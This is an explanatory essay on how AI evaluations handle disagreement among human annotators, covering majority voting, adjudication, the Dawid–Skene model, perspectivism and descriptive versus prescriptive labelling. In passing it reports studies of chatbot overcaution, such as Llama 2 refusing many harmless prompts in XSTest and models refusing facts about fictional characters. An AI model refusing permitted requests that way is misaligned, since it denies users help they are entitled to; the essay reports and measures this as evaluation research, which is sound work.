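# Treating annotator disagreement as data in AI evaluation

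## Annotators, gold labels and disagreement

Evaluating an AI system usually requires people to judge its output, although a chess program can be evaluated by whether it wins under the rules. There is no such rule for whether a chatbot's reply to a delicate medical question counts as a refusal, so someone has to read the reply and decide. Evaluators divide the material into items, each a single thing that a person labels, such as one reply, comment or image. They give the items to annotators, who assign each one a label from a fixed list.

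Evaluators use the labels in two ways. They sometimes use them to measure the system directly, for example by counting the replies labelled "refusal" and reporting a refusal rate. They also use them as the answer key for a program that does its own labelling, such as a toxicity filter or a language model that judges in place of human annotators. For both uses, evaluators normally want exactly one label per item, called the gold label, which they treat as correct. A full set of gold labels is a "gold standard" or "ground truth".

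*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. Three of the researchers labelled every reply as a full refusal, partial refusal or full compliance. They agreed on between 93.8% and 98.4% of replies, depending on the model, and discussed the rest until they settled on one label for each. The headline result, based on these final labels, is that one version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

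When a language model is the judge, trust in thousands of labels can depend on a few gold ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label 100 replies to harmful requests and settle their disagreements. GPT-5.5 matched the settled labels on 95 of the 100 for the basic question of whether the reply complied, and it was then used to label 3,200 replies from 16 models. The two researchers had agreed on that question for all 100 replies and only had to settle finer features. But they had already done three pilot rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the labeling scheme after each, so their perfect agreement partly reflects the revised instructions.

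### Four replies and a majority vote

In an invented example, ten annotators independently label each of four AI replies to a borderline medical request as "refuses", "partly answers" or "answers".

| Reply | Refuses | Partly answers | Answers | Most common label | Annotators who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | refuses | 10 of 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | refuses | 6 of 10 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | refuses | 4 of 10 |
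| D | 5 | 0 | 5 | none (tie) | 5 of 10 for each |

The usual way to get gold labels from such a table is a majority vote, which gives each item its most common label. (No label has a true majority on C, but in practice the most common label is still used.) For A, B and C, no other single label would match more of the ten people's answers. But the vote also makes the three items look identical, so a reply that everyone took for a refusal has the same gold label as one that six of the ten people did not take for a refusal.

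Using gold labels also changes the totals. Annotators chose "partly answers" 7 times out of 40, but that label doesn't appear in the gold labels. They chose "refuses" 25 times out of 40 (62.5%), while the refusal rate computed from gold labels is at least 75%.

The refusal rate is at least 75%, and the exact figure depends on how the evaluator handles D, where the vote is tied. Tossing a coin gives either 75% or 100%. Dropping the item gives 100%, because the other three items are all labelled refusals. An eleventh annotator would break the tie, but one person's reading would then decide the label. Recruiting an odd number of annotators from the start prevents ties only when there are two labels; with three people and three labels, each label can still get one vote. None of these fixes records that half the annotators saw D as a refusal, half saw it as an answer, and nobody saw it as anything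 in between. A reply that opens by declining and then supplies the information anyway could produce that pattern, if some people judge it by the stated refusal and others by the content.

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, grants that majority voting makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. A dissenting label on such a question is probably a mistake, and outvoting it is effective and takes little effort. Majority voting becomes a problem when evaluators also use it for questions where dissenting labels aren't mistakes.

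*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows what is lost when annotators' labels are reduced to a majority. Three researchers labelled 50 responses as refusals or non-refusals, and a panel of three models labelled the same 50. The panel matched the human majority on 45 (90%). It matched all 39 responses on which the researchers were unanimous, but only six of the 11 on which they split two to one, which is close to chance. In each of the five mismatches, one researcher had given the same label as the panel. Two of the five were refusals to give out facts about fictional things, including the medical records of Sherlock Holmes. Fifty items is a small sample, but the pattern isn't limited to refusals.

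Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, studied 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each of which three native speakers of the dialect had labelled as sexist or not. Models erred more often on comments the annotators disagreed about. GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained for the task earned fairly similar scores against the majority labels but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice about modest dress as sexist, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. The overall scores don't show this difference, which a moderator choosing between the models would want to know about.

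Majority labels may not closely match any single annotator's labels. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a study in which 13 radiologists read 427 images, and none matched the majority on more than 89% of them. In another study, on recognising emotions, raters matched the majority less than half the time on average.

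### Adjudication

Some evaluators settle disagreements by adjudication, in which the annotators discuss a disputed item, or another person rules on it, until one label remains. *XSTest* used this method. Its advantage over a vote is that discussion can expose a misreading shared by the majority. It can also produce a reason for the label. Li and colleagues noticed that models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, and their instructions tell annotators to judge a reply by what it delivers. Under that rule, the imagined reply D is labelled "answers", and the five people who said "refuses" have made an error.

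Whether an annotator who disagrees with the gold label has made a mistake depends on whether the evaluator wanted the annotator's own judgement or the application of a rule. If the dataset keeps only the final label, later users can't tell that the label was ever in question. Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. Cabitza and colleagues cite research on identifying Parkinson's disease in which raters disagreed in over half of cases and still disagreed on some after structured group deliberation.

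### Inferring a hidden true label

Voting gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight them differently when the correct labels are unknown. They considered patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable.

Dawid and Skene estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, since knowing either would make it possible to estimate the other. An evaluator starts with a provisional guess at the labels, such as the majority label for each item, and estimates every annotator's error rates as if the guess were right. The evaluator then uses those rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, re-estimates the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This is the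 expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure".

The error rates for each annotator form a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that person is to choose each label given each possible truth. Once the evaluator has those tables, the probability that item *i* truly has label *k* is

$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

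Here $z_i$ is the hidden true label of item *i*, $\pi_k$ is how common label *k* is overall, $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator *j* gave to item *i*, and $C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that this annotator would give that label if the true label were *k*. For the label "refusal", the formula multiplies how common refusals are by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if this reply were a refusal. It does the same for the other labels, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

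To apply this to the four replies, suppose the three labels are equally common and every annotator picks the true label 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Each extra vote that one label has over another then multiplies the odds in its favour by eight. On B, "refuses" leads by two votes, so the odds are 64 to 1 and the model's probability of a refusal is about 98%. On C, the leading label has odds of 8 to 1 over each of the other two, which gives it a probability of 80%. D stays at fifty-fifty. But if one of the five people who chose "refuses" on D picks the true label 90% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time, the probability of a refusal rises to about 69%.

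For B, six of the ten people said "refuses", and the model returns 98%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 98% is the model's confidence that "refuses" is the one true label and that the other four people were wrong. It doesn't measure how many people see the reply as a refusal. Xu and Jurgens (2026) write in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement in language technology, that disagreement in models of this family reflects unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items. Later versions weaken this assumption by adding a difficulty level for each item, but most still assume one true label.

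The calculation also multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. If five annotators all judge a reply by its opening words, their errors are not independent, but the model still treats their agreement as five separate pieces of evidence.

The method is still a sensible tool for tasks that do have a right answer, and researchers now apply it to panels of language models. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it, with the same independence assumption, to estimate which verdicts of a panel of model judges are risky. *AGORA* (2026) compares it with a new way of combining judges' ratings, and proves that if the quality of the items varies along a continuous scale, the method's sorting of items into classes leaves an error that more data can't remove.

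In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) compare two models of labeling. The conventional one, borrowed from survey research and psychology, treats each label as the item's true value plus error from the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable habits and temporary causes such as fatigue. In the other, the true value itself can differ between annotators. The paper also offers a test of which model fits a dataset better.

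If the labels describe how people read the reply, B's 6/4/0 split is itself the finding. Six of the ten annotators took the reply for a refusal and four took it for a partial answer. Adding more annotators would give a more precise estimate of that split, but however many were added, they would not show that the four were wrong.

### How the alternative arose

The idea of keeping the counts developed in work on medical texts. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expresses between two highlighted terms. One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a skin and organ disease. Some workers said that the drug causes the disease and others that the disease is a side effect, and either reading is reasonable. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement carries information and listed seven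 "myths" of annotation. The first is that every example has one correct interpretation. Another is that more detailed guidelines help. In their experience, such guidelines raise agreement by forcing people into choices they may not believe in.

They proposed counting how many workers chose each relation for each sentence and keeping all the counts. One sentence had 13 votes, all for "symptom"; another had four for "cause", three for "associated with" and four for "other", a split much like reply C's. They still treated workers who consistently disagreed with both the crowd and every other individual as low quality. The distribution over relations looked the same with 20 workers per sentence as with 30, but different with 10, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact shares in the four-reply example.

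Aroyo and Welty's experiments support the claim that a single label misdescribes some items and that the spread of labels helps to find them. Their statement that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" goes further than this evidence, because annotators agreed completely on some of the sentences.

Between 2021 and 2023 a group of researchers developed this observation into a research programme. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that evaluation should take disagreement into account instead of relying on one gold label. Cabitza and colleagues named the wider position perspectivism and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect many labels per item but may still reduce them to one at the end, while strong perspectivists keep them all through training and testing. The ten-person table is only weakly perspectivist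 if a majority vote then reduces its labels to one.

In 2022, Plank proposed "human label variation" as a common term for plausible differences between annotators' labels. Researchers had been writing about disagreement, subjectivity, hard cases and human uncertainty, often without reading one another. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold, whereas two labels for the same item may both be fine. The term excludes errors, such as lapses of attention, but telling errors from variation is hard, and Plank acknowledged that this problem had been largely overlooked. She also pointed out an inconsistency in her field, where most papers that proposed methods for learning from varied labels still tested those methods against gold labels.

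By 2026, treating disagreement as data is an established line of research. A survey by Xu and Jurgens, which appeared that January, covers 117 papers. It counts 21 on models that infer a hidden truth, eight on models that make a separate prediction for each annotator, and 11 on models that place annotators in a shared mathematical space, so that what a model learns about one person helps it predict others. Researchers first tried to predict the consensus label, then the labels of individual annotators, then those of groups, and recently the full distribution of labels, though few models do this yet. In a recurring competition, Learning with Disagreements, teams try to predict how annotators' labels will be distributed. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on its third edition.

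Everyday practice has changed less. In 2022, Plank called aggregation the most widely adopted solution, and *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, still describes majority voting as standard. It also calls majority voting a form of discrimination, because a group that is always outnumbered among the annotators always loses the vote. The sample tilts towards that criticism, since only 55 of the papers come from ACL and NeurIPS, the two more technical venues searched, and the rest come from conferences on human–computer interaction and the ethics of computing. The review is therefore better evidence of what critics have found than of how often engineers ignore those findings.

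Xu and Jurgens also chose their papers selectively, favouring tasks such as toxicity and stance detection where disagreement is likely to be meaningful. They acknowledge that researchers in this field tend to treat disagreement as a given property of the data, when it depends partly on how the annotation was set up, and that confusion or fatigue can look just like a difference in perspective. For example, ten tired annotators with vague instructions could produce the same 6/4/0 split as reply B.

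## Deciding what the labels describe

An evaluator can't interpret a 6/4/0 split on reply B without first deciding what each label describes. It could describe the reply, one annotator's judgement, the judgements of a whole population, or what a written rule implies. The annotation form can look the same in all four cases. Reply D, which five annotators labelled "refuses" and five labelled "answers", shows how much the choice matters.

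| The label is a claim about | What "refuses" asserts | What the even split on D means |
|---|---|---|
| the reply | This reply is a refusal | At least five annotators are wrong, and the counts don't show which |
| one annotator's judgement | I take this reply for a refusal | Ten reports that can all be true |
| a population's judgements | One member of the population takes it for a refusal | Perhaps half the population sees a refusal |
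| a written rule | The rule counts this reply as a refusal | Some annotators misapplied the rule, or the rule doesn't cover the case |

Ten people are a very small sample for a claim about a population. Even if the evaluator drew them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share who see a refusal runs from about 19% to 81%. More annotators would narrow that range, but an evaluator who wants to know what the rule implies needs to reread the rule instead. D is an answer under Li and colleagues' rule, however many people disagree.

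Evaluators make mistakes when they collect labels with one idea of what the labels describe and report them with another. They can easily turn "half our annotators took this for a refusal" into "our annotators are only 50% accurate", which is a different claim and may be false.

### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) gave evaluators of language technology a simple way to make this choice by distinguishing descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement, so the dataset works like a very detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one belief, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. The terms come from linguistics, where descriptive work studies how people use language and prescriptive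 grammar sets rules for how they should use it.

They ran an experiment to show the difference. They took 200 Twitter posts from an existing hate speech dataset and randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same posts as hateful or not, in the same order, but with different instructions:

- The descriptive group read "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and a request to ignore what other people might think.
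- The prescriptive group read "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", a request to ignore their own feelings, and a link to detailed guidelines.
- The control group got the prescriptive question with a short definition (abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members) and no further guidelines.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.90% | 0.20 |
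| Prescriptive | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two figures for the descriptive group imply that people labelling at random, in the same overall proportions, would have agreed about 67% of the time, so 73.9% is only a small improvement over chance.

The control group's result is probably the most useful for an evaluator. Its members had a definition and an objective-sounding question, yet they agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. An evaluator who writes a one-sentence definition of "refusal" may therefore believe that annotators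 are applying a rule when they are mostly giving their own opinions.

The team wanted disagreement, so they sampled only posts on which the dataset's original three annotators had split two to one. The figures therefore don't show how much people disagree about ordinary posts. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply somebody else's definition of hate speech fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the definition in the guidelines is correct.

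Prescriptive annotation suits an organisation that needs one specified behaviour, such as a social media company training a filter on its own content policy. Disagreement is then a problem to fix, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. The method also makes the chosen belief visible, so outsiders can challenge it. But somebody has to choose that belief, and may do so without consulting the people it affects. Guidelines also can't cover every case, even when they are as long as the 300 pages that Facebook's moderators had, according to a 2021 leak.

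Descriptive annotation suits an evaluator who wants to know how people see a system's output, for example how acceptable users would find a moderation decision. Like a survey, it requires the evaluator to say whom the annotators represent, and getting a representative spread of views on each item can take dozens or even hundreds of people. Röttger and colleagues mention one project that gathered toxicity labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 posts.

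They consider neither approach better in general. They criticize datasets that follow neither, because these record no interpretable range of opinion and apply no consistent rule. They reviewed 11 English-language datasets on abusive language and judged that two did not clearly follow either approach. One of these gave annotators 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a post "uses a *problematic* hashtag", which left annotators to decide what counted as problematic.

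Even clearly prescriptive datasets usually lack a record of how annotators used the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators report both the label they chose for each item and the guidelines they applied. If the annotators of reply D had done so, the evaluator could see whether the two camps had used different guidelines or had read the same one differently.

### Asking about features and asking about violations

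An evaluator with a written rule can ask annotators whether an item breaks it, or ask only about the features the rule mentions and work out the violations from their answers. If the rule bans obscene comments and an annotator says a comment is obscene, it seems to follow that the comment breaks the rule.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two methods give the same labels. They invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some crowd workers, who did not see the code, said whether each feature was present in an image or comment. If a worker said yes to any of the three, the researchers counted a violation. Other workers read the code, said whether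 the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item under each method.

People found fewer violations when the researchers asked about violations directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The difference between the methods was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals whose features drew dissent from at least 20% of labellers, it was significant for about 63%.

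Part of this gap could be an artefact, because one mistaken "yes" among three questions is enough to produce a violation. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the people judging violations were also less likely to report the feature itself, for 11 of the 12 features. Missing context doesn't explain the gap either, because the researchers told a further group what the judgement was for, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, and their labels still differed from the direct judgements. Changing the order of the questions, or asking about compliance instead of violation, made no significant difference.

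Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the item the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, perhaps because a wrong accusation can hurt someone in a way that a wrong description doesn't. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

Classifiers trained on the feature labels also predicted too many violations. They lost about as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted, or 50% to 95% of the training data thrown away. These were small image and text classifiers, so the loss may be a different size for a large language model that is given the rule, but the difference between the two sets of human labels doesn't depend on the model.

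The two papers use "descriptive" in different senses. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for questions about features, and they count both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as descriptive because in both the annotators assess whether something is present. An AI evaluator may get different violation rates by asking "Does this reply give a dose?" and "Does this reply break our policy on medical advice?", even if the policy bans only giving doses. Which rate is correct depends on the purpose. Balagopalan and colleagues test against people's direct judgements of whether a rule was broken because they want automated systems to reproduce human decisions, but they leave open whether people should settle the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically.

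### The argument against a single label

So far, keeping the spread of labels has looked like one option among several, which an evaluator may or may not have a use for. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a single label is a mistake for certain items. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Careful annotators with the same instructions still disagree about some items.
2. Asking more annotators doesn't make the disagreement go away.
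3. No further fact or instruction would settle it.
4. So a single label misdescribes those items.

Most people now accept that careful annotators disagree. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, hired ten professional annotators for seven tasks from commercial practice, such as sorting bills into spending categories. All ten labelled about 50 trial items per task. The researchers collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then independently labelled each of 1,500 items per task. Kappa was 0.84 for sorting bills into 31 categories, but only 0.39 for a yes-or-no task on the privacy of medical information. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain this range, since the same pool of people did all seven tasks.

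*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) is the best-known test of the claim that disagreement persists. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

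If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve with one peak, though the curve might be wide for a hard pair. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. Then they checked which model better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside. A second peak that came from a few careless people in the ratings used for fitting would have made those predictions worse.

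For 20% of the pairs, the flexible model found a second peak with substantial weight (above 0.2), and very rarely a third. The extra peaks generally helped to predict the new ratings, so they were real features of how people answered. For one pair, raters split over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. But for most pairs, a single peak described the ratings just as well. The study therefore supports the claim that disagreement persists for a sizeable minority of items, and equally supports the usual assumption that the majority have one answer.

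Persistent disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer. A trick question in arithmetic can divide a thousand people in the same proportions as it divides fifty, even though half of them are wrong. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that no further fact or instruction would settle the matter, which is the hardest of the three claims to defend.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because they lack context and imagine different situations. They had people rate pairs of single words, then the same words inside sentences, then with a whole paragraph as background. The variance of the ratings grew with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They call this result exploratory because long texts are tiring and tired people give scattered answers. But fatigue shouldn't split people into two camps, and their measure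 of such splits also rose, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences. It was almost unchanged for paragraphs, at 0.22, so fatigue could well explain the last increase in variance.

### Would better guidelines settle it?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light, asking people to use their best judgement, so their results can't show how detailed guidelines would have affected disagreement. Röttger and colleagues compared light instructions with detailed guidelines on posts they had picked for being divisive, and annotators who were given the guidelines agreed almost 94% of the time. A natural objection is that much "inherent" disagreement is just the result of incomplete instructions.

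*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates ambiguity in the sentences being labeled from gaps in the guidelines, and treats the gaps as design flaws that clearer instructions can repair. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure in which people who disagree about an item discuss their criteria and then write a guideline for similar cases. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish four sources of disagreement: annotators who fail to follow instructions, incomplete instructions, items that contain too little information, and questions that depend on personal values or beliefs. Even for questions that depend on values, the remedies they list are better instructions and a refined set of labels.

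Ke and colleagues take the opposite view of their own data, attributing the disagreement left after their revisions to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to inconsistent readings of the rules. Their main example is a bill from the Leisure Tea House. The guidelines put beverages under "Food & Dining" and leisure venues, such as bars and chess rooms, under "Culture & Leisure". Three annotators chose the first category and two the second. But this looks very much like two readings of a rule with a gap in it. A trial on 50 items can't reveal every such gap in the next 1,500, but adding a line that assigns tea houses to a category would close this one.

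That extra line would make the annotators agree, but its writer could equally well have chosen the other category, so the agreement wouldn't reveal anything about tea houses. The same is true of reply D. The ten annotators would all call it an answer if told to "judge a reply by what it delivers", and a refusal if told to "judge a reply by its stated position". Neither rule would change how D strikes them when they read it without a rule. The prescriptive group in the hate speech experiment was told to set their own feelings aside, so their agreement isn't evidence that their feelings had converged.

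*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) draws a philosophical distinction between three sources of disagreement: unclear or competing meanings, missing or conflicting information, and facts that are themselves partial or plural. More information can settle the second kind. If the annotators of D were unsure whether the dose it gave was real, they could look it up. But if they know exactly what the reply contains and differ only over whether "refuses" means declining in words or withholding the content, no fact about the reply will help. An instruction helps only by replacing the question with a narrower one.

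The defensible claim is therefore that no further fact would settle the disagreement, and no instruction would either unless it changed the question. This argument works for descriptive annotation, where the question is how people judge the item and any single label for D misreports half of them. It gives no reason to avoid single labels in prescriptive annotation if the evaluator has a rule that covers the case and says openly that the rule was a choice. The argument also applies item by item, so reply A can have a single label without misreporting anyone, because all ten people called it a refusal.

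### Perspectivism and its claim to cover medicine

Perspectivism, the position of Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, turns this argument into a general policy for building datasets. Its weak form still permits a single final label and is easy to satisfy. Under their definition, even a meeting in which experts discuss an item and agree on a summary counts, provided that everyone can speak, so the adjudication in *XSTest* would qualify. A more demanding method within the weak form is to collect at least 12 labels per item, keep the majority label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise drop the item. A six-to-four split like reply B's would fail that test.

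The strong form of perspectivism, which keeps every label, is the real departure from ordinary practice. Perspectivists expect it to protect minority views, help models with borderline cases and give useful information to people who rely on a model's advice. They also acknowledge that it requires more annotators and methods that don't fit standard tools, and that evaluation is harder without a single answer key. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines strong perspectivism slightly differently, requiring that the model's output also represent several perspectives.

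Perspectivists reject a sharp division between subjective and objective tasks. Cabitza and colleagues place every task on a spectrum according to how far people's judgements agree, and regard both ends as ideals that no real task reaches. In their published abstract, they explicitly extend the approach to tasks that most people consider objective, such as medical decisions. As evidence, they cite low agreement among specialists, including a kappa of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer, and 0.29 and 0.23 for two tasks that involve reading electrical recordings from patients.

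We can conclude from these numbers that medical labels are less secure than the term "gold standard" suggests, but not that several answers are correct. Kappa is the same whether two pathologists disagree about a slide because the grading scale is vague, which would support the perspectivist reading, or because one of them missed something, which would not. Cabitza and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they suggest weighting the contributions to find the most reliable ones when agreement is this low, which makes sense only if some are better than others.

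Most research in this tradition has dealt with plainly subjective tasks such as labeling hate speech, as *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) points out. That paper extends the research to public health, where factual knowledge also matters. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which applies perspectivism to political science, concedes that the boundary between tasks that should and shouldn't have one ground truth is still poorly defined.

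### Right answers and right actions

Some items have a right answer, which limits what can be learned from a spread of labels. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of whether a bill passed. If annotators disagree about that, some are mistaken, and it makes sense to give more weight to the competent ones and keep a single label. The same goes for whether the dose in a medical reply matches the official guidance. If 40% of annotators believed it did, that would not make the dose 40% correct. The figure would describe the annotators' beliefs, which might be important to someone studying how patients misread advice.

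One item can raise both kinds of question. An evaluator can ask separately whether reply D contains the information the user asked for and whether it comes across as a refusal. The first question is close to a matter of fact, so the evaluator can keep one label for it and all ten for the second, which depends on the reader.

Another objection is that a system isn't necessarily right to give a reply just because 90% of annotators find it acceptable. Moral philosophers have long separated descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right, from the question of what is right. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, place their work in descriptive ethics. Their dataset has 625,000 judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, each paired with the distribution of verdicts from members of an online community. From a model that predicted those distributions perfectly, we could learn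 what that community thinks of a quarrel between flatmates, but not whether the community is right.

The difference matters because a descriptive dataset also records people's prejudices. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Their labels may accurately describe their reactions, but a filter that copied those labels would treat many harmless posts unfairly.

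An evaluator who concludes that a system should give a reply because people accept it must also explain why those people's judgement counts. This is easy for some qualities, such as whether a joke offends its audience, which is largely up to the audience. It is much harder for danger, because most people can be wrong about whether two drugs are safe to mix. Prescriptive annotation needs the same kind of justification, since its guidelines encode the view of whoever wrote them, but it has the advantage that outsiders can read the guidelines and dispute them. Deciding whose view should prevail when the system can only do one thing is a separate problem.

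### How qualitative researchers treat the same problem

Social scientists who analyse interviews and other texts have for decades used labels, called codes, that openly describe somebody's reading. In deductive coding, researchers apply a scheme they already have, much as in prescriptive annotation. In inductive or "open" coding, they develop the codes while they read. *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis* (Chen, Lotsos et al., 2024) describes the aim of open coding as capturing as many aspects of the material as possible, with no single correct result, so scoring a coder against an answer key makes little sense.

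Researchers can still evaluate codes without an answer key. Chen and colleagues merge several coders' codes and measure, among other things, how much of the merged set each coder covers and how much each coder's emphasis differs from the others'. To test these measures, they had a language model code an irrelevant conversation and compared the result with codes for the real one. The model's coverage dropped to 35.6%, and its divergence from the other coders rose from 64.9% to 75.7%.

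*From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this tradition with data annotation, using 101 papers on subjective labelling tasks. Qualitative researchers usually do the coding themselves, can revise the codes as they go, and stop when new material no longer produces new ideas. Annotation projects typically hire outsiders, fix the labels in advance, and stop when the dataset is large enough. The paper recommends letting annotators add labels in their own words and explain their choices.

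Reply D is a good case for that advice. Its annotators had three labels, and nobody chose the middle one, "partly answers". A qualitative researcher would probably have added a code such as "declines, then answers", and all ten annotators might have chosen it. An evaluator who wants to compare refusal rates between systems can't keep adding labels partway through, but can run a small open-ended trial first and then settle the list.

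## Collecting independent labels and separating mistakes from real differences

Four of the ten annotators labelled reply B "partly answers", and the counts alone don't show whether any of them did so by mistake. An evaluator who wants to treat the split as data therefore has to collect more than the labels. A sound procedure has six steps:

| Step | What it protects |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the question and fix the answer format | Everyone answers the question that the evaluator will later report on |
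| 2. Recruit annotators | The labels come from the people whose judgement matters, and those people read the items |
| 3. Hide other annotators' labels and any model's suggestion | Ten labels are ten separate judgements |
| 4. Store each label with a code for the annotator | The evaluator can follow one person across items |
| 5. Ask for a short reason | The evaluator can tell a misreading from a different reading |
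| 6. Repeat some items later | The evaluator can see how settled each person's judgement is |

How many annotators to recruit depends on how precise the results have to be.

### How the question affects disagreement

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually show people two replies and ask which is better, because they expect comparisons to be more reliable than ratings. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this on 720 conversations, each with two replies from a language model. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course rated single replies from 1 to 5. At another time, they compared the same replies in pairs, saying which they preferred and by how much. Two people labelled each item, the same two in both formats.

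The comparisons were no more reliable than the ratings. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for ratings. But the annotators mostly disagreed about different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item.

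Some of that shift may be ordinary inconsistency. People change some of their answers when they get the same question twice, and the study didn't compare either format with a repeat of itself. With two annotators per item, a single changed answer can also move an item into or out of the ambiguous set. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that disagreement in one format will show up in another. For example, all ten annotators might say that B is more of a refusal than C, and the evaluator wouldn't learn that they disagree about whether C is a refusal.

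### Keeping labels independent

Ten labels are ten separate pieces of evidence only if each annotator decided alone. If annotators can see a running tally, the later ones may follow the earlier ones, and a nine-to-one split could mostly reflect the first two people's choices. Discussion can be useful, but it should come after everyone has submitted a first label, and the evaluator should keep those first labels.

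Annotators who never see each other's work can also lose their independence if several of them ask the same chatbot for the answer. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The real figure is probably higher, since some use goes undetected, and 60% of the researchers with over five years' experience had noticed it. The most common clues were a machine-like writing style and suspiciously fast work.

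*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that detectors of AI-written text are poorly suited to annotation because labels have no writing style. Evaluators can still check timing, warn workers against using chatbots, or disable copy and paste, but determined workers can get round all of these.

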